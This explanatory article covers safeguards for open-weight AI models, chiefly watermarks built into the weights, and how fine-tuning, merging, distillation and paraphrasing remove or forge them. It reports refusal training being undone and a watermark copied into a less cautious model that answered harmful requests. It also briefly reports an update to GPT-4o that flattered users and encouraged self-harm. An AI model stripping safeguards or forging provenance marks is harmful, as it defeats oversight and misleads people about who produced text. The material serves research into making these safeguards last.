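# Irremovable watermarks, filters and hardware controls for open-weight AI models

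## What would a safeguard on a freely downloadable model have to withstand?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, are public. Developers often release these models with safeguards, such as training to decline harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes a hidden signal that identifies the output as machine-made. Anyone who downloads a copy can alter or remove these safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Researchers have therefore proposed safeguards meant to stay in place after release, including watermarks written into the weights, training that makes the model resist tampering, and chips or encryption that limit where it can run. The value of these safeguards depends on what someone with a copy of the model can do to them.

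### What the downloader controls

A finished model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI describes on its Kimi site as "3T-class", has roughly three trillion of them. Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A downloader can then change the model at will but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and several theories of irremovable safeguards rely on that limit.

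A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software splits the user's prompt into tokens and runs them through the model's weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate routine, called the sampler or decoder, picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In a closed service, all of this happens on the developer's servers, but an open-weight model runs on the user's machine, so the user controls the weights, the software around them and how each token is chosen.

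The downloader's control over sampling, the last step, already rules out one family of safeguards. Many watermarks for AI text nudge the sampler toward certain tokens. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) points out that a downloader can rewrite the sampling code and recover the unmarked model with no loss in quality. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which describes a platform for watermarking open models, says the owner has to train the signal into the weights before release, because a user who chooses the decoder can leave out an external watermarking step.

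Anyone who downloads the model can also change its weights, and four kinds of change matter most here. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, such as a company's support tickets. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually to get the abilities of each. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, so that a small model gains some of a large model's abilities without copying its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes all four among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

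Most people who modify open models have ordinary reasons. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. It found a fivefold rise in quantization and a new layer of intermediaries who adapt the original developers' models for efficiency and for artistic work. Download counts do not record motives, but Casper and colleagues put the number of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face.

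Laufer and colleagues also traced which models descend from which. IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had 146 recorded derivatives across five generations. Its eighteen direct derivatives were five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions, and all the later generations came from two of the fine-tunes. A safeguard in the original would have had to survive several changes in a row, made by people who had never dealt with IBM or with one another.

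### What a closed service can do, and for how long that matters

The operator of a closed model can screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, fix weaknesses, and withdraw the model altogether. It loses these remedies when it releases the weights openly. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

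Taking down a model's official download page still slows its spread, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Copies already made keep working. A safeguard therefore has to hold up without repairs, staying as it was on release day while methods of attack improve.

People value the same openness that makes these models hard to safeguard. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists benefits such as private hosting that sends no data back to the provider, adaptation to particular tasks, a stable base that no provider can change or discontinue, and safety research that needs access to the weights. Any safeguard that takes these away makes the model less useful, even when it works.

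The stakes depend on what open models can do, and they are close behind the best closed ones. The most recent overall estimate, dated December 3, 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each leading open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index, and counted the days since. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind what the companies have internally.

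Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. On hacking ability, where the release of open models worries governments most, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's researcher Barry, placed the leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that is about six months older. The estimates differ by test and by model, but all are under a year. A downloadable model will therefore probably be able to do within a year whatever closed services filter out today, and only a backstop could then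 prevent that use.

### Three places to put a safeguard

A safeguard can sit beside the model, in the weights or in the hardware.

Some safeguards run in separate software beside the model, such as a filter that screens prompts and answers, or a decoding-time watermark, which the sampler adds as it picks each word. AISI notes that users can trivially disable such tools, since the model runs just as well without them. They are still somewhat useful because they protect people who don't want to remove them, and other developers can build them into their products.

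Some safeguards are built into the weights, the same numbers that make the model useful. These include refusal training, leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and in-weight watermarks, which are hidden signals that the weights produce regardless of the software running them. Because these safeguards are not separate components that a user can delete, the user has to alter the weights to remove them, which may damage the model.

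Hardware controls tie the model to particular chips. The developer might release the weights only in encrypted form, for use inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. This could in principle stop users from removing an external filter. However, Casper and colleagues observe that hardware-locked models are not open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot independently run the full model. If somebody extracts the unencrypted weights, the lock does not restrict the use of those copies.

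### What "irremovable" can mean

Claims that a safeguard is permanent are hard to compare because people use the word in three ways. It can mean that the safeguard is impossible to remove, that removing it would wreck the model or cost about as much as training a new one, or that removing it would be expensive but still cost much less than training a new model.

The plain meaning of "irremovable" is "impossible to remove", which is also the hardest standard to meet. Rosati and colleagues (2024) define a version of it, which they call strong resistance, in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. Let f(t) be a score for how harmful the model is after t steps of training on harmful data, and let φ be the highest score the developer will accept. Strong resistance requires f(t) ≤ φ for every t, however large. No known training method achieves this when the attacker can change the model's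 weights freely. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

Theoretical work on watermarks mostly aims to ensure that removing the watermark ruins the model. Christ and colleagues define this as a game. The developer draws a secret key, uses it to watermark a model and gives the result to an attacker. The attacker wins by returning a version that the detector no longer flags and whose loss of quality stays under a fixed limit. The watermark counts as unremovable if every attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. Under this definition, an attacker may still be able to remove the watermark by accepting a greater loss of quality.

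The definition also needs an assumption about what the attacker knows. Somebody able to train a comparable model could ignore the watermarked one, so Christ and colleagues restrict their proof to attackers who are uncertain about what high-quality text looks like. This may not describe real downloaders well. Someone who also has an unmarked open model of similar quality knows a good deal about high-quality text, and may not need to remove the watermark at all. No safeguard can put more difficulty in an attacker's way than getting the nearest substitute would, and with several strong open models in circulation, that can be far easier than training a model.

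A safeguard that is merely costly to remove has what Rosati and colleagues call weak resistance. The harm score may eventually pass the threshold φ, but only after a minimum number of training steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. Their framework assumes the attacker cannot afford to train a model from scratch. Removing the safeguard is ruinously expensive if the minimum is high enough, but only an inconvenience if it takes a few hours on a rented machine.

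Much of the literature aims for safeguards that are ruinous to remove, but its experiments come closer to testing whether removal is difficult. Researchers try several attacks, each limited in training steps or in damage to the weights, and report whether the safeguard held. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the computing, data, skill and lost model quality that removal requires, but a failed one doesn't establish a minimum, because an untried method may require less. This has happened repeatedly, and Casper and colleagues cite several defences that withstood some forms of tampering but not others.

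### Why one removal can serve everyone

One person can remove a safeguard and share the altered model with everyone else, which spreads the cost of removal across all its users. Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack on that scale may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If one person spends $50 to remove a safeguard and 10,000 people download the altered weights, the cost per user is $50 ÷ 10,000, or half a cent. If removal cost a thousand times as much, the cost per user would be $5.

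Someone must first do all the work of removing a safeguard, but can then share the altered weights. Developers therefore need to plan for the most capable person willing to share them, and the average user's skill hardly matters. People also share ways around a closed service's safeguards, but the problem is milder there because the operator can see these tricks and block them. Altered weights keep working after the developer learns of them.

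There are some obstacles to removing a safeguard and sharing the altered model. Hosting platforms can take down altered models, although Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and others struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. Anyone who downloads an altered model from a stranger also risks that the stranger has added something else to it. If restoring a dangerous skill takes expert data that few people have, few people can be the first to do it, but Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether obtaining such data is a real bottleneck. These obstacles do more to protect a safeguard against rare, specialised knowledge than one against something that thousands of hobbyists want and know how to restore.

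### Accidents call for a lower standard

Users can weaken a safeguard by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users eroded a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the regression. Even modest resistance helps in these cases, because the users aren't looking for a weak point and won't try a second method if the first leaves the safeguard intact. A safeguard that survives typical fine-tuning and quantization would prevent many such accidents, even if a determined attacker could remove it in an afternoon.

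A safeguard also has to allow harmless training. Rosati and colleagues include "trainability" among their conditions for a good defence, meaning that the protected model should learn harmless new tasks about as quickly as an unprotected one. They treat this condition as optional because a defence without it would still block attacks, but they warn that people with no harmful purpose would then be pushed to undo the defence just to continue their training. The unprotected copies would then be available to everyone else.

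A developer who builds on somebody else's fine-tune also inherits any accidental damage it caused. The developer often has little information about that damage, since Laufer and colleagues found that documentation tends to get shorter from one generation of models to the next.

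## How can a text watermark be put into a model's weights?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but a detector with the right secret key can find. It is a content watermark, meaning that it marks what the model writes. A model fingerprint instead identifies the model itself, through a hidden behaviour or a pattern in the weights that the owner can check for. *SAME* (2026), for example, gives an open model a hidden "private vocabulary" and tests whether it survives fine-tuning. A fingerprint can help a developer show that somebody else's product is a copy of its model. It doesn't help a teacher find out whether an essay came from that model, because the model's ordinary text need not contain any trace of the fingerprint.

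Several in-weight watermarks for text adapt methods that software applies during decoding, and the decoding-time versions are easier to follow.

### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a decoding-time watermark that much later work builds on. Before the model writes each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. A setting called γ (gamma) fixes the green list's share of the vocabulary. The split changes from one token to the next, so a token that is green in one place may be red in another.

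The software then makes the green tokens more likely. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The watermark adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the logit of each green token. Suppose two words each have a 50% chance of coming next, and only one is green. A bonus of 2 raises the green word's probability to about 88%. When only one word makes sense, the bonus changes very little. A stricter version bans red tokens, which could stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

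The detector needs the text and the key, but it doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. Somebody who writes without knowing the lists will hit a green token about γ of the time, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how much the count typically varies by chance. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is (130 − 100) ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, a threshold that unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000.

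If the detector counts 108, z is only about 1.1. Roughly one unmarked text in eight would score at least that high, so the result doesn't prove that the text is watermarked or that a person wrote it. A longer sample could settle whether the text is watermarked, because the same 54% share of green tokens would give a z of 4 over 2,500 tokens.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with a bonus of 2. Passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of passages passed the threshold. Most of those that failed were low-entropy, meaning the model had little freedom in choosing the next token. Some of these were human writing that the model had memorised. Repetition can also make human writing look watermarked. If a phrase happens to be green, a person who uses it twenty times collects twenty green tokens, so the detector should count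 each repeated phrase only once.

### The marks that closed services use

Closed services now watermark text in this general way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that carry the watermark. Other large providers have signed the same EU code of practice as Anthropic and plan their own watermarks.

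SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These methods replace the random number normally used to choose between plausible words with one computed from the key and the last few words, without adding a bonus to any word. In Aaronson's version, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a score r between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to that token.

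Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and their keyed scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The software raises each score to the power of one divided by the word's probability, then writes the word with the higher result. Here it writes "overcast", because 0.7^(1/0.4) is about 0.41 and 0.5^(1/0.6) is about 0.32. Over many different contexts, it still chooses "grey" 60% of the time, which is why Anthropic can say that the watermark has no practical effect on quality. The detector recomputes the scores for the words in a text and checks whether they are higher than chance would explain.

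Outsiders have trouble confirming that such a watermark is present. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested Claude for one without the key. Ten versions of a published test found nothing on a model that Anthropic said was watermarked. A redesigned test found an unusual shift in word choice in that model, but not in two Claude models then listed as unmarked. The planned analysis was still inconclusive, partly because the model refused some kinds of prompt more often than others. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

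These watermarks also depend on how the software samples words. Anthropic warns that six older Claude models may not carry the watermark reliably when a customer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Ordinary software for running open-weight models doesn't add a watermark, so a downloader can lose it without trying to remove it. To avoid this, the developer has to put the watermark in the weights.

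### Training a model to imitate a watermarked one

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues used distillation to put a text watermark into a model's weights. They took a "teacher" model with a decoding-time watermark and trained a "student" model to produce the same watermark without the watermarking software.

In the first of two methods, the watermarking software adjusts the teacher model's probabilities for the next token, and the student model learns to produce the adjusted probabilities itself. Training reduces the gap between the student's probabilities and the adjusted ones, averaged over every position in a large collection of ordinary text. The two models must divide text into the same tokens, or their probabilities can't be matched.

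In the second method, the teacher generates a large amount of watermarked text, and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. Gu and colleagues used 640,000 passages of 256 tokens each, about 164 million tokens. This method takes more work, but the student can use a different vocabulary from the teacher's, and whoever trains the student needs only the teacher's outputs.

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, as both teacher and student, and tested passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the median p-value, which is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high as the passage. Unmarked text has a median of 0.5, and smaller values mean a clearer mark. "Earlier tokens" are those that, together with the key, determine which words the watermark favours.

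| Watermark | Earlier tokens | Teacher with software | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0 | 6×10⁻¹⁶ | 2×10⁻¹⁷ | 2×10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list | 1 | 4×10⁻¹⁸ | 7×10⁻⁹ | 8×10⁻⁷ |
| Green list | 2 | 9×10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson | 2 | 1×10⁻⁷⁵ | 2×10⁻¹² | 3×10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson | 3 | 5×10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson | 4 | 4×10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

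The student learns a mark well only if it is simple. If the green list doesn't depend on earlier tokens, it is the same in every context, and the student only has to learn to prefer the words on it. If the list depends on one earlier token, there is a separate list for every token in the vocabulary, and if it depends on two, there is one for every pair. More training helps somewhat: when Gu and colleagues trained five times longer on the two-token green list, the median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012, but the student's mark was still far weaker than the teacher's.

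The marks that are easiest to learn have other weaknesses. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi note in *OpenStamp* (2026) that a single fixed list is easier for an outsider to work out from samples. The green-list bonus also affects the writing. Gu and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a larger model predicts the text; lower values usually mean more fluent writing. The unmarked model scored 11.8. With the one-token green list, the teacher scored 16.5 and the two students 17.6 and 19.2. The student mostly failed to learn the subtler marks, which are closer to what closed services use.

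When the student did learn the watermark, changing the sampling settings didn't remove it. The signal became stronger at low temperatures, and it survived random edits to about 20–30% of the tokens. However, Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text removed the watermark.

Distillation also lets somebody copy another company's watermark. Gu and colleagues collected watermarked text from a safety-trained chat model that refused every harmful request in their test, and used it to train a less cautious model, which then answered 71% of the harmful requests. The harmful answers had a median watermark detection p-value of 0.002, so someone using a detector might well have attributed them to the original model. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can show that a machine wrote a text, but that nobody should use it to blame a particular model.

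Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that such forgery matters less for open models, because anyone who can download a watermarked model can get it to write something harmful, and the text will carry a genuine mark. This is a fair point, but it supports the same conclusion, that a mark from an open model is very weak evidence of who is responsible for the text.

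### Hiding a small change in one layer

Distillation takes thousands of training steps. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) avoids training by adding a small random number to each weight in part of a single layer. The developer draws these numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and keeps them as the secret key. Users can run the altered model with any software, at normal speed.

No word is green in this scheme, so the detector has to look for something else. Given a text, it takes the original model and calculates how each weight in the chosen layer would have to change to make the text more likely. These values form a list called the gradient. If the altered model wrote the text, the gradient should point slightly in the same direction as the secret changes, because those changes made the model more likely to write it. The detector measures the agreement as

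ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y|x)⟩ / (σ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖)

where ξ is the key, σ is the typical size of the added numbers, and ∇ log p(y|x) is the gradient for text y written in reply to prompt x. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the length of the gradient puts every text on the same scale.

If the text is unrelated to the key, ψ follows the standard bell curve exactly, no matter who or what wrote the text. The detector can therefore convert ψ into a p-value in the same way as the green-list z. This gives GaussMark a reliable false-positive rate with almost no assumptions about human writing. It is harder to guarantee how often GaussMark detects marked text. The proof of that rate assumes that the model responds nearly linearly to small changes in its weights.

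In tests on three open models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, the mark was easier to find in longer texts. It was weakest in Phi-3.5 Mini, whose answers leave less room for choice between words. Quality barely changed. Llama 3.1 8B solved 61.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with the mark and 63.0% without it, while the other two models did slightly better with it. The detector nominally needs the prompt, which will rarely be available, but the results hardly changed when Block and colleagues altered or removed parts of the prompt.

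GaussMark's reported detection rates look less impressive next to the green list's. Block and colleagues mostly count a text as detected when p is below 0.05, a threshold that would also flag about 50 of 1,000 honest student essays. Bakshi and colleagues compared the methods at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. On one kind of text, GaussMark caught 64% of marked passages from one model and 40% from another, while the green-list software caught over 99% from both. *MarkTune* (2025) tries to narrow this gap by using the GaussMark score as a reward in further training.

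The developer also has to keep the original weights private. Anyone with both versions of the model can subtract one from the other to find the secret changes. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in OpenStamp, which also hides its signal in an added set of numbers. So developers can't use such a scheme to mark a model they have already released.

### The "unremovable" watermark

Christ and colleagues also add secret random numbers, but they add them to the biases in the model's last layer, where it is possible to prove something about removing the watermark. In some models, this layer has a bias for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, which is a fixed number that the model adds to the token's logit regardless of the context.

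For each bias, the developer draws a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation ε (epsilon) and adds it to the bias. This makes some tokens slightly more likely in every context and others slightly less likely. Adding 0.5 to a token's bias multiplies its odds relative to an unchanged token by about 1.65. The result resembles a fixed green list on which every token has its own bonus or penalty.

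One of the two detectors uses a suspect model's weights. It checks whether the model's biases differ from the originals in the direction of the secret numbers, so it can identify the model as a fingerprint would. The other detector needs only text. It adds up the secret numbers for all the distinct tokens in a passage and flags the passage if the total is high enough. In ordinary writing the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel out, but marked text contains more tokens with positive numbers.

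"Unremovable" here means that an attacker has only a negligible chance of removing the mark at an acceptable loss of quality. "Negligible" means that as the problem size n grows, the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. In the main theorem, quality loss is the straight-line distance between the attacker's biases and the original, unmarked ones, and a loss of up to εn/√(log n) counts as acceptable.

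Christ and colleagues' proof assumes that after seeing the marked biases, the attacker's uncertainty about each original bias follows a bell curve centred on the marked value, with the same spread ε for every token. The attacker's best guess at the original model is therefore the marked model, and the attacker has no indication of which way any particular bias has moved.

This makes the original biases very hard to find. The original and marked biases are two points in a space with n dimensions, and the watermark disappears once the attacker moves far enough from the marked point back towards the original. A short step in the right direction would be enough, but an attacker who doesn't know that direction has to guess. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every guess is nearly at right angles to the correct direction, so the attacker must move a very long way to make any progress,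 which ruins the model.

Adding the watermark moves the biases a distance of about ε√n. Removing it without knowing the direction requires moving them about εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of n = 50,000 tokens, these distances are about 224ε and 12,700ε, ignoring constant factors, so removal moves the biases nearly 60 times as far as adding the watermark did.

That result covers the detector that reads the weights, while a further theorem, which needs more assumptions, covers the detector that reads text. It assumes that the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer, that the text contains enough different tokens, that the model had enough freedom in choosing them, and that the altered model's probabilities stay reasonably close to the original's. Under these conditions, the text detector will almost certainly flag what the altered model writes. A separate proof shows that it rarely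 flags text written without the key.

### Assumptions that real models break

The most serious problem is that many open models have no biases in the last layer. Gloaguen and colleagues say that no prominent open architecture has them. The developer would have to add biases just to carry the watermark, and a downloader could find them and switch them off. *OpenMarkX* makes the same criticism. The theorem also assumes that the attacker is unsure what the original biases were, but in a model that never had any, the attacker knows that they were all zero.

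Even if a model does have biases, a downloader may know more than the theorem assumes. The watermark favours the same words in every context, and Bakshi and colleagues point out that researchers have reverse-engineered fixed word lists like this. An earlier unmarked release of the same model would reveal all the original biases.

Downloaders can also change far more than the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the new model to find bias changes with the same effect, but they leave a formal proof to future work. Their measure of quality also simplifies by counting any change from the original biases as damage, although fine-tuning can change weights and make the model more useful.

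The guarantee for text is also weak at realistic lengths. It limits the chance of missing a marked text to about e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. If ε is 0.3 and a passage has 100 distinct tokens, that limit is about 44%, so the detector could miss nearly half of such passages and still meet the guarantee. Most of the 300-token answers in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens. A larger ε strengthens the signal but changes the model more and can make its writing repetitive.

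Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two OPT models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. With ε at 0.5 or more, the text detector caught at least 80% of marked answers from the smaller model. They also simulated an attacker who adds more random noise to the larger model's biases. When this noise was as large as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. Unmarked text from these models scored about 60 out of 100 for quality. With twice as much noise and ε at 1, the score fell to zero, and the detector still caught at least half of the answers.

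These results fit the theorem, but the experiments used random noise, which is what an attacker who had learned nothing about the watermark would try. They therefore test the watermark only when the theorem's main assumption holds, and don't show how well it would survive an attacker who had studied the model.

### Cleaning the text instead of the model

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it from a text without making the text much worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. Their definition lets the developer use the model's internal workings to add the watermark, so the result also covers watermarks in the weights.

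The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a new version of an answer is at least as good as the old one. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes to an answer, some of which keep its quality, and that enough such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the answer is still good enough, and repeats. After enough rounds, the text is still a good answer but no longer has any connection with the secret key. A detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of all good answers, or it would flag people's writing too, so the final text will almost certainly pass as unmarked. Its meaning may differ from the first version's, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter to, say, a student who wants any essay that would get the same grade.

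The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermarking method the developer used. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three decoding-time watermarks in Llama 2 7B. The average detection scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below a common threshold of 1.645. GPT-4, as the judge, only slightly preferred the original texts.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested attacks of this type and found that the assumptions are less secure in practice, which makes removal far less certain than the theory implies. The edited texts lost their connection with the originals slowly, and the automatic judges were wrong about 20% of the edits. One editing tool took 213 seconds per step, so a hundred steps would take about six hours. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to become easier as models get better at judging and rewriting text, and faster models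 would also cut the time. The attack can't work on prompts that have only one good answer, because there is nothing to vary, but a watermark can't work there either.

Both theorems can be true because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can do and must achieve. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' proof can recognise good text and has to remove the watermark from only one answer. Christ and colleagues' attacker has to produce a whole unwatermarked model and has no information about good text that would help locate the original biases. Christ and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a reason for limiting what their attacker knows.

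A real downloader is closer to the attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe. As they point out, a model that can write good answers can usually judge them too, so the marked model could serve as the judge. But this attacker has to clean every text separately, whereas one person who removes the watermark from a model can share the unmarked model with everyone. An in-weight watermark could therefore still identify a lot of text from people who never try to clean it, as long as it survives the usual fine-tuning, merging and quantization of open models. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing methods against those changes and found none that was truly durable.

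## Do text watermarks survive changes to the model?

Text watermarks built into a model's weights usually survive compression, but merging and fine-tuning weaken them, often until they can't be detected. Gloaguen and colleagues call a watermark durable if it survives the changes people ordinarily make to open models. They argue that a watermark that isn't durable fails at its main purpose, because sharing and running edited versions is one of the main uses of open models.

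### Ordinary changes to Llama 2 7B

Gloaguen and colleagues put four marks into Llama 2 7B, changed each marked model, and had it continue 100 news passages for 200 tokens each. They used distillation to add two of the marks, the green list and a scheme that picks words using a fixed secret sequence of random numbers. The other two were GaussMark and the random biases of Christ and colleagues. The changes included quantization, merging, fine-tuning and pruning, which sets some weights to zero to save memory.

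The table gives the true-positive rate, the share of marked passages the detector caught. At the threshold used, the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked text, so a rate close to 5% means the mark has practically gone. With only 100 passages per test, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Change to the marked model | Green list (distilled) | Secret sequence (distilled) | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
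|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 77–78% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 76–89% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Merging, 50% unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Merging, 70% unmarked original | 17% | 11% | 83% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |
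| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |

Quantization and pruning did little damage to the watermarks. Engineers design both to keep the smaller model's behaviour close to the original's, which also preserves the watermark. The watermark biases used by Christ and colleagues survived merging best, but a user can simply switch them off.

Fine-tuning did the most damage. After 500 steps on web text, or about 8 million tokens, the detector caught fewer than 50% of passages for every mark. LoRA, a popular and cheaper kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, did less damage. Detection of the green-list mark fell to 76% after 500 steps and 52% after 2,500. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried confining the green list to weights that fine-tuning usually changes little. This helped slightly in merges, but after 2,500 steps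 on web text the detector again caught only 22% of passages.

The mathematics row makes the watermarks look more durable than they are, because the detector was still run on news passages. When Gloaguen and colleagues ran it on answers to mathematics questions instead, none of the watermarks was durable. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics, so the watermark fades fastest in the text they are most likely to generate.

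The model didn't get worse as it lost the watermark. The perplexity of the green-list model fell from 6.6 to 5.5 over those 2,500 steps on web text, which suggests more fluent writing. A short training run of a kind people do anyway was enough to remove the mark, whereas removing an irremovable watermark should substantially reduce the model's quality.

### Why a mark fades when nobody attacks it

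Merging a watermarked model with the original weakens the watermark. An in-weight watermark is a small difference between the marked and original weights, and a plain average of the two models keeps only half of that difference. The merging method that Gloaguen and colleagues used preserves slightly more of the biases of Christ and colleagues. It multiplies them by sin((1 − t) × 90°), where t is the unmarked original's share of the mix. An even merge therefore keeps 71% of their strength, and a merge with 70% of the original keeps 45%.

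Fine-tuning works against the mark more directly. A watermarked model uses certain words more often than ordinary writing does, and fine-tuning on ordinary writing reduces that excess. Suppose the mark has raised a green word's probability from 50% to 88% in some context. If the new training text uses that word half the time in that context, training pushes the probability back towards 50%. Training pushes against any difference between the model's writing and the text it should learn to imitate, including the watermark.

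Experiments in *OpenMarkX* support this explanation. Fine-tuning a watermarked Llama 3 8B on ordinary text destroyed the watermark, while fine-tuning on watermarked text preserved it. *OpenMarkX* also compares the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning with the direction that would erase the watermark fastest. Most of the change served the new task, but it aligned with that direction 160 to 440 times more strongly than a random change would.

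The detector might also have failed because the mark had changed into a form it could no longer detect. To check, the researchers retrained the detector on the fine-tuned model. Detection rose from 17% to only 29%, compared with 92% before fine-tuning, so most of the signal had gone.

### Training the mark to last

*OpenMarkX* introduces OpenMark, a watermark designed to address a weakness in distillation. The developer normally fixes the green lists in advance, and the model learns them imperfectly, but the detector still checks for the original lists. OpenMark trains a small second network together with the model. This network reads the previous ten words and gives every possible next token a score between −1 and 1. Training adjusts both networks to each other until the model favours high-scoring tokens. The detector then averages the scores of the tokens in a text.

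To make the watermark last, the developer also trains on text with the watermark reversed, so that it favours low-scoring tokens. The developer uses this text to find which weight changes would erase the watermark, and trains the model to be less sensitive to them.

On Llama 3 8B, OpenMark's detector caught 99% of marked passages before any changes to the model, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It caught 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics and 37% after 1,500 steps, compared with 48% and 23% for the best rival methods. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenMark's detection rates after fine-tuning were 43% and 17%. When the marked model was merged in equal parts with the unmarked original, the detector caught 57% of passages at the 5% false-positive rate and 28% at the 1% rate.

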